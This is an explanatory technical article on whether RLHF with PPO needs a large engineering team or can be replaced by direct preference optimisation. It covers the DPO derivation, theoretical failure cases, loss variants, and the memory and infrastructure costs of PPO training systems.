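# Does RLHF need a large engineering team, and can direct preference optimisation replace the full pipeline?

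## What are RLHF and DPO, and what is in dispute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Classic RLHF fits a second model, the reward model, to human comparisons of responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons with a single loss function, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement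 learning loop.

Because RLHF takes much more work than DPO, practitioners have argued since 2023 over whether it is worth the extra effort. Some hold that doing RLHF well takes a specialised engineering team, and that everyone else has to settle for DPO. Others think the choice of algorithm matters little compared with the data.

### The three stages of the classic pipeline

In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) illustrates the method with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. A pretrained model might well continue with similar requests, since lists of questions are common on the web.

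Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this first. People write good responses to many prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the standard form of the pipeline with the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. After SFT, the model answers, but its answer may suit an encyclopedia better than a child. One of Lambert's two sample responses mentions the Apollo program and collecting surface samples, while the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely.

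Most people can pick the better response for a six-year-old at a glance, and doing so is often easier than writing a model answer from scratch. That judgement produces a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The second stage trains a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, to be

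$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. In words, the bigger the lead in score, the more likely the preference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over pairs of chosen ($y_c$) and rejected ($y_r$) responses.

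Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from noisy judgements. A formula that predicts probabilities can tolerate some of that noise.

In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, generates a response (a rollout) to a prompt. The reward model scores the rollout, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Reinforcement learning is used because sampling discrete tokens is not a smooth operation, so the score can't be passed back through it as ordinary training would require.

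Left to maximise the score alone, the policy would drift. It might find that short cheerful sentences score well and produce them for every prompt, including one from a tax lawyer. The objective therefore carries a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

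Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts. The goal is to maximise the average score of the policy's own responses, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures this departure as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. For example, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has about $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, the reference model.

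Besides preserving style, the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the reference model's. The reward model learned from responses like these, and its scores become unreliable on others. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses varied, because without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

In 2022, labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

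### Offline, semi-online and online training

In the third stage, the policy learns from responses it has just produced. Other methods learn from responses collected beforehand, perhaps from a different model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place these possibilities on one scale. They train one copy of the model and generate responses with another, and they count the number of training updates $s$ between each time the trained weights are copied to the generating model.

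- Online training has $s = 1$. Every update uses responses from the current policy.
- Semi-online training refreshes the generating copy every so often. Lanchantin and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.
- Offline training has $s = \infty$. The responses exist before training starts and never change.

PPO is at or near the online end of the scale, since in practice it often makes a few updates on each batch of rollouts before generating more. DPO began as an offline method, but its loss works on preference pairs from any source, so it can be used anywhere on the scale. The loss function and the freshness of the responses are therefore separate choices, although comparisons of PPO and DPO usually change both at once.

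Older papers use the same words differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses "online data collection" to mean that people kept labelling new responses while the policy trained. A system can fit one sense much better than the other. InstructGPT's policy trained on fresh rollouts throughout, but most of its human comparisons were of responses from the earlier, supervised models.

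### What DPO removes

DPO starts from the same objective and Bradley-Terry model as RLHF, but combines the second and third stages into one. Its loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The developer no longer trains a separate reward model, generates rollouts during training, or runs PPO with its extra networks. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 issue of his Interconnects newsletter, Lambert estimated that adding the loss to existing training software took four to six lines of code. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as more stable to train and simpler to implement. DPO still needs preference pairs, a reference model, usually a round of SFT beforehand, and a way to evaluate the result. Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to take their pairs from public datasets,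 which removes the labelling cost but limits those users to the preferences the datasets contain.

### From 2019 to the argument of late 2023

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to combine the main parts of RLHF for language models: a reward model trained on human choices, a KL penalty, and PPO. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Summarisation took 60,000, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked this, perhaps because copied text is easy to check for accuracy.

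The paper also describes an early engineering problem. The team gathered labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time in one distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run. They decided to collect labels in batches in future.

InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of that year. Many groups outside the large companies then tried to reproduce RLHF, and most struggled. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that most supposedly aligned open models in the spring of 2023 had undergone only SFT. DPO appeared that May, and it matched or beat PPO in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Open developers took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made it work well, in models such as Zephyr and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2.

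That success started a public dispute, which Lambert recorded in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* On 21 November the RLHF researcher Raj Ammanabrolu objected that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it involves no exploration and no reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, answered theoretical criticisms with modifications to reduce overfitting. By the end of the month Sasha Rush, who works on language models, was asking whether PPO was inherently necessary.

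There was little evidence on either side. The Starling team, which built an open 7-billion-parameter model, had tried DPO, seen no significant gain over its starting model, and released a model trained with online reinforcement learning instead. But the starting model had already undergone another form of offline preference training, which may have already achieved the gains DPO could offer. In an Nvidia comparison, PPO did slightly better than DPO, but Lambert considered the DPO learning rate high. He called none of this evidence conclusive, which seems right because neither result isolates the effect of the algorithm.

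### The case for a team, and the case against

Louis Castricato, who founded the open RLHF group CarperAI and worked on scaling PPO there, said in a February 2024 interview with Interconnects (*Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*) that doing PPO really well takes infrastructure that the average person neither has nor is willing to pay for. He said DPO gives such a person most of the benefit for a small fraction of the compute. If the developer computes the reference model's probabilities in advance, DPO takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, which hobbyists run on consumer graphics cards. Castricato thought PPO could work extremely well for people who had the infrastructure.

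Lambert has reported similar views from inside the industry. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, from mid-2024, he described colleagues who considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken, and off-the-record talk that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". Nobody had told him which evaluations that average covered, so the number is hard to use. He also raised an organisational argument in late 2023, when he asked whether leading laboratories' practice of training the reward model separately from the policy matters for stable RLHF at scale. DPO doesn't allow this separation because it learns both at once.

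Headcounts for this work are scarce. The RLHF Book, also by Lambert, mentions technical teams of tens to hundreds of people and budgets in the millions of dollars, but those figures cover training language models as a whole, not PPO alone.

Lambert has also argued the opposing case. In December 2023 he wrote that data, tooling and evaluation held back open RLHF more than the choice of optimiser did. He credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to better data and a search over training settings, and said DPO helped mainly by being easy enough to run that people could do that search. If he is right, a group that builds a PPO system before fixing its data has put its engineers on the wrong problem. The data can also be the expensive part. In November 2023 he estimated that a dataset broad enough for a general reward model would cost on the order of millions of dollars.

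Developers have since stopped treating the two methods as strict alternatives. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe open recipes from 2024 that run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a correct answer or a passed test. The question of what the reinforcement learning machinery buys remains, and it breaks into three claims that evidence can test separately:

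1. Online RLHF is harder to build and run than DPO.
2. Online RLHF gives better results from the same base model and the same preference data.
3. The difference in results is worth the cost of a team.

Few people dispute that online RLHF is harder than DPO. The open questions are how much harder it is, and whether the difficulty comes from the algorithm itself or from immature tools that someone could fix once for everyone.

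Most of the confusion is about quality. A company that runs PPO usually also has its own labellers, a stronger base model and more computing power, so the quality of its product is weak evidence about PPO. A fair test compares PPO and DPO using the same data and base model. If PPO still does better, the cause could be its loss function or its training on fresh responses from the model. Separating the two takes a further experiment in which DPO also trains on fresh responses.

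Whether the difference justifies a team depends on the developer's goals. In 2026, Lambert roughly estimated that DPO achieves "~80% or more" of the final performance, without tying the figure to a benchmark. That might be enough for a university group, but a company competing to have the best model on the market would need more. InstructGPT used 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare responses, and a developer who wants new preference data still needs people for that work with DPO. DPO removes only the need for engineers to build and maintain the reinforcement learning loop.

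## How does DPO avoid the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop?

A formula links every reward function to the policy that is optimal for it. RLHF learns a reward function and then searches for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead treated the policy in training as optimal for some unknown reward, used the formula to work backwards to that reward, and fitted it to the preference pairs. Fitting the reward also trains the policy, because the same weights define both.

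### Four steps from the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The first step is to solve the objective that PPO approaches through trial and error. For one prompt, the policy should maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ gives an equivalent minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

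Now define a new distribution over responses,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

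The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of differences in reward. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens each.

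The second step rearranges the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

A response's reward is therefore $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping the second term loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

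The third step substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. With $\rho^*(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, this leaves

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho^*(y_1)-\rho^*(y_2)]\big).$$

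The sum that nobody could compute is gone, and each log-ratio needs only two probabilities, which a language model can supply directly.

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and so $\rho_\theta$ in place of $\rho^*$. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_c)-\rho_\theta(y_r)]\big),$$

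and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the ordinary reward model loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\rho_\theta$, in place of a separate network's score. In that sense DPO still trains a reward model, but the reward model is the policy.

### The gradient and a worked example

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\,\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_\theta(y_c)-\rho_\theta(y_r)\big), \qquad w=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_r)-\rho_\theta(y_c)]\big).$$

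The difference after $\nabla_\theta$ points the update towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair contributes. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, the model's text could degenerate.

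Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the two models give one pair these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −100 | −98 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −95 | −101 | −6 |

The two changes differ by 8, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a margin of 0.8. The policy's implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.690$. The loss is $-\log 0.690 = 0.371$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.310$. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. This pair's weight has therefore fallen by over a third. If the margin were −0.8, the weight would be 0.690.

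A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the reference model. The weight in this example would fall to 0.05 only if the difference between the two changes grew from 8 to about 29.

### What a training step needs

A DPO training step uses two models, the policy and the frozen reference model, and generates no text:

1. Run the policy on the chosen and rejected responses and add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens.
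2. Get the same two sums from the reference model.
3. Compute the margin and the loss.
4. Update the policy's weights. The reference model's weights stay fixed.

Both responses already exist, so a model can process all the tokens in a response at once, which is faster than generating a rollout one token at a time. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its sums in advance and remove it from memory before training starts. Lambert says this reduces peak memory by about half.

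By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and they raised $\beta$ to 0.5 for summarisation. The learning rate is easy to get wrong. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that surprisingly low learning rates were one of the things developers had to discover in 2023 before DPO worked well.

DPO's derivation assumes that the reference model generated the responses, but those in public datasets usually came from another model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using it as the reference. If not, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, then use it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

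The KL penalty also works differently in DPO than in PPO. It enters only through the derivation of the loss, and offline DPO never samples from the policy to measure how far it has moved from the reference model. Lambert calls the resulting KL distance static because $\beta$ and the dataset fix the solution in advance. An RL system can measure the distance during a run and adjust the penalty.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

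The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF aim at the same policy under ideal conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved a more general version of this result. The two methods share an optimum when all of the following hold:

- Both use the same reference model, the same $\beta$ and the same true preference probabilities, as if from unlimited data.
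- RLHF's reward function is the exact minimiser of the Bradley-Terry loss, and that minimum occurs at finite rewards.
- The policy can represent any distribution over responses, and training finds the exact optimum of each objective.

For the optimum to be unique, the compared pairs must also cover every response that the reference model can produce.

Human preferences following the Bradley-Terry model is not one of the listed conditions. If they don't follow it, reward model training and DPO fit the same wrong model to the same data and reach the same imperfect fit, so this does not by itself favour PPO. The conditions that are listed never hold exactly in practice, and when they fail, the two methods can produce different results.

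### Finite data and missing responses

Suppose people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss keeps falling as this difference grows, so its optimum gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty, which should prevent this, has no effect.

People may rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of labellers can still agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, three independent labellers will all choose it about half the time. If each pair has only one label, every preference looks unanimous.

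Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved towards giving A all the probability at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that RLHF resists this better because its reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still balance them. This is plausible, but they tested DPO only on toy problems. Real DPO runs usually stop long before the margins grow without limit, and the researchers accept that early stopping can curb the problem.

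Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\rho_\theta(y_c)-\rho_\theta(y_r)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO sets a finite target for the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. In the worked example the difference is already 8, so an IPO update would shrink it, while a DPO update would widen it.

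Responses missing from the data cause a separate problem, which more labels on the same pairs can't fix. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses where the data compare only two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between those two, but the third's probability could be 1% or 98% without changing the loss. DPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on ratios. In language, nearly all possible responses are missing from any dataset, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises from the pairs it trained on. RLHF's reward model must generalise too, but PPO at least scores the responses that the policy currently produces and penalises drift from the reference model.

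The constraint is loose even for responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO limit the change in the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far each one moves from the reference model. In the worked example, policy log-probabilities of −104 and −107 would give the same loss of 0.371, although both responses would be less likely than before training.

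### Preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, which limits the preferences it can express. If 73% of people prefer A to B, A leads B by one point. If 73% prefer B to C, B also leads C by one point. A then leads C by two points, so the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, even though they are neither irrational nor circular. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts about 66%, 66% and 80%.

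*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit using triangles of responses. For each comparison, it takes the log-odds of the preference, which equals the difference in score in the Bradley-Terry model. If a set of scores fits the preferences, the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A sum to zero. In the example they sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The measure is the average squared sum over random triangles, which is zero exactly when some set of scores fits the preferences.

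They then bound DPO's error by separate terms for this misfit, for limited model capacity and for limited data. A larger network can make the capacity term arbitrarily small, and more data shrinks the data term, but neither affects the misfit. The bounds cover how well DPO predicts preferences, which doesn't guarantee that it produces good responses. Wills and colleagues note that a policy can rank a pair correctly by its implicit reward while giving the rejected response the higher probability. In the worked example, if the policy's log-probabilities were −99 for the preferred response and −96 for the rejected one, the margin would be positive, at 0.2, but the policy would still be about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

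### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues' first step assumes the policy can be any distribution. But a real network has a fixed number of weights, and changing them to favour one response also changes the probabilities of others. The network may therefore be unable to represent the ideal policy, in which case DPO and RLHF can produce different second-best policies even with unlimited, noise-free data.

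*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and start with equal probability. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so making B more likely makes A, the best response, less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between B and C. People prefer B, so DPO raises $\theta$ to match that preference, and the probability of A falls.

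With $\beta = 2$, the example works out as follows. The DPO row is the limit as comparisons of B and C come to dominate, and the RLHF row assumes an accurate reward model.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.88 |
| RLHF | 45% | 23% | 32% | 1.13 |

DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. If most comparisons were between A and B instead, DPO would lower $\theta$ and raise the average reward to 1.09. Gopalan and colleagues prove the general result that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards the policy can express, where the number of comparisons of each pair determines how closeness is measured. RLHF's second stage weights responses by how often the policy produces them, so the mix of pairs in the data matters much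 less once the reward model is accurate.

The example proves that the failure is possible, but its policy has only one adjustable number, while a language model has billions of weights. It therefore doesn't show how serious the failure is in practice.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extend the analysis to RLHF's weak point, since a reward model can also be too limited to represent the true reward. With unlimited data and exact training, they find:

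| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

They tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another model's scores as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, RLHF with the true reward beat an online form of DPO. Online DPO won when they limited the reward model instead. Both results match the theory, but freezing half of a small network is a much cruder limit than a developer would choose.

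Shi and colleagues also give a reason why the policy may be the weaker part. A reward model only scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token, so its weights must encode how good the possible continuations are from every point in the text. This is more complicated and takes more data to learn. In a constructed two-token task where only a few of many features affect the reward, they proved that a separate reward model can take advantage of this sparsity while DPO can't, so DPO needs many more comparisons for the same accuracy. On real preference data, with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model did increasingly better than DPO's implicit reward as the dataset shrank. This counts against the idea that DPO suits groups with little data, although such groups may still lack the means to use a reward model once they have one.

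### IPO, SimPO and other variants

Researchers have published dozens of changes to the DPO loss, most of them aimed at one of the problems above. Besides IPO, the better-known ones include:

- Conservative DPO assumes that some fraction of the labels are wrong. If the fraction is 10%, the best margin for a pair is about 2.2 instead of infinity.
- Offset DPO requires a larger margin for pairs where the preference is stronger. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also uses more than the bare choice, by adding ratings, but its guarantees still assume a sufficiently expressive policy.
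- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which merges the two stages and removes the reference model.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by a set margin $\gamma$.

SimPO's loss for one pair, with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, is

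$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

These losses can give different rankings for the same pair. Suppose the chosen response in the worked example has 49 tokens and the rejected one has 101. The policy's average log-probability per token is then −2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy therefore ranks the pair incorrectly by SimPO's measure but correctly by DPO's.

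Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. The base model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1%, IPO 31.7% and AuxDPO 39.3%.

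Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with the wider literature. Lambert cites *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur*, a 2025 comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, among other work, for the view that the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. AuxDPO's lead comes from its developers' own comparison, and such results depend heavily on how carefully the experimenters tuned each competing method.

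## What has to be built and kept running to do RLHF with reinforcement learning?

A PPO training step starts with only prompts, whereas a DPO step runs two models over existing text. A PPO system therefore has to generate responses, score them, train the model on them, and send the updated weights back to the program that generates the next batch. Most of the engineering in RLHF goes into this loop, because its parts run best on different software and different arrangements of graphics processors (GPUs).

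### One PPO step, from prompts to new weights

Besides the policy, the reference model and the reward model, PPO needs a fourth language model called the critic. The reward model gives one score to a whole response, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. At each point in a response, the critic predicts the reward the complete response will get. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over one sentence, that sentence probably helped.

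Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, describe how PPO systems work and present a faster one, now an open framework called verl. Each batch in their speed tests had 1,024 prompts of 1,024 tokens, and each response was 1,024 tokens long too. One step on a batch runs as follows:

1. The policy generates a response to every prompt, one token at a time.
2. The reward model reads each finished response and scores it.
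3. The reference model computes the log-probability of each token in the response. The KL penalty comes from comparing these values with the policy's own.
4. The critic predicts the final reward from each position in the response.
5. From the scores, penalties and predictions, the system works out an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic expected.
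6. The policy trains on the batch so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and the critic trains to predict better. Sheng and colleagues made eight updates per batch.
7. The generating program receives the new policy weights, and the next step starts.

Unlike the reward model, which stays fixed throughout, the critic has to be updated during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the critic estimates the rewards of the current policy, so its predictions go out of date as the policy changes.

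Generating responses is the slow part because a 1,024-token response takes about 1,024 passes through a model, each of which has to wait for the one before. Scoring the finished response takes a single pass. Extra GPUs let the system work on more responses at once or make each pass somewhat faster, but the passes for a single response still have to run one after another.

### Why generation and training run on different software

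In training, a GPU processes thousands of tokens together and spends most of its time on arithmetic. In generation, it has to read the model's weights from memory each time it adds one token to each response, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Generation also needs a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them. Training instead has to store gradients, the optimiser's running averages, and activations (intermediate results used to compute the gradients).

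Most RLHF systems generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and train the model with Megatron, DeepSpeed or PyTorch's own tools. The inference engine and the training software give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can make training unstable.

The jobs also call for different ways of dividing a model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across GPUs. This saves memory on each GPU, but the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and a share of the batch. With eight GPUs and a 7-billion-parameter policy, a developer might train one copy split across all eight GPUs, then generate with four copies, each split across two.

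Sheng and colleagues measured how much this matters on 16 GPUs. They kept the eight-way division for training and varied the one for generation. Dividing a 7-billion-parameter model into two pieces for generation cut generation time by 60.3% compared with using eight pieces for both jobs. For a 13-billion-parameter model, four pieces worked best and cut the time by 36.4%. Using fewer pieces than this didn't help further, because each GPU then had to hold a larger share of the KV cache.

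Training and generation lay out the policy's weights differently, so the system has to rearrange, or "reshard", the updated weights after every training phase. A 70-billion-parameter policy has 140 GB of weights at two bytes per parameter. When training and generation use separate GPUs, moving those weights can take up to 36.4% of the total step time.

### How much memory the models need

Besta and colleagues count four stored values for each parameter in training: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. At four bytes per value, each parameter needs 16 bytes. A frozen model stores only the parameters, at two bytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 GB of memory during training and 140 GB when frozen.

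The table applies these figures to models of equal size. It counts one copy of each model, spread over as many 80 GB GPUs as it needs, and leaves out activations and caches.

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 2.52 TB | 32 |
| GRPO, which drops the critic | Policy | Reference, reward | 1.40 TB | 18 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 1.26 TB | 16 |
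| DPO with cached reference values | Policy | None | 1.12 TB | 14 |

PPO needs exactly twice the memory of ordinary DPO, and the critic accounts for nearly all of the difference. Shrinking the critic and reward model to 7 billion parameters each would reduce PPO's total to about 1.39 TB.

Caching the reference values cuts DPO's memory use by 11% here, whereas Lambert reports a saving of half. His figure would fit a system that keeps gradients and optimiser state off the GPU, because the GPU would then hold two equal sets of weights and caching would remove one.

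The 16 bytes per trained parameter is an assumption, and real systems vary. Sheng and colleagues stored weights at two bytes and the other three values at four, which makes 14 bytes if the system keeps no extra high-precision copy of the weights. PPO would then need 2.24 TB, or 28 GPUs.

The caches can be large too. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stores about 0.33 MB of KV cache per token. If all 1,024 responses in Sheng and colleagues' batch were generated at once, the cache for the prompts and responses would reach about 0.7 TB by the end of generation. Generating the batch in smaller groups, one after another, takes less memory but more time.

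On these figures, PPO needs four standard eight-GPU servers and DPO needs two. The extra hardware is expensive but doesn't by itself require a specialised team. The harder problem is getting four models and two kinds of software to work together at a reasonable speed.

### CarperAI's experience with 100 billion parameters

CarperAI ran into this problem while building trlX, an open RLHF library. It began as a version of Hugging Face's TRL library with support for DeepSpeed, but the developers eventually rewrote it all. Louis Castricato told Interconnects that the group typically used about 100 GPUs for PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, and mostly tested at around 100 billion. By the arithmetic above, PPO on a 100-billion-parameter model needs at least 3.6 TB of memory, or 45 GPUs of 80 GB. CarperAI therefore used roughly twice that minimum, which doesn't allow for activations,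 caches or a tolerable speed.

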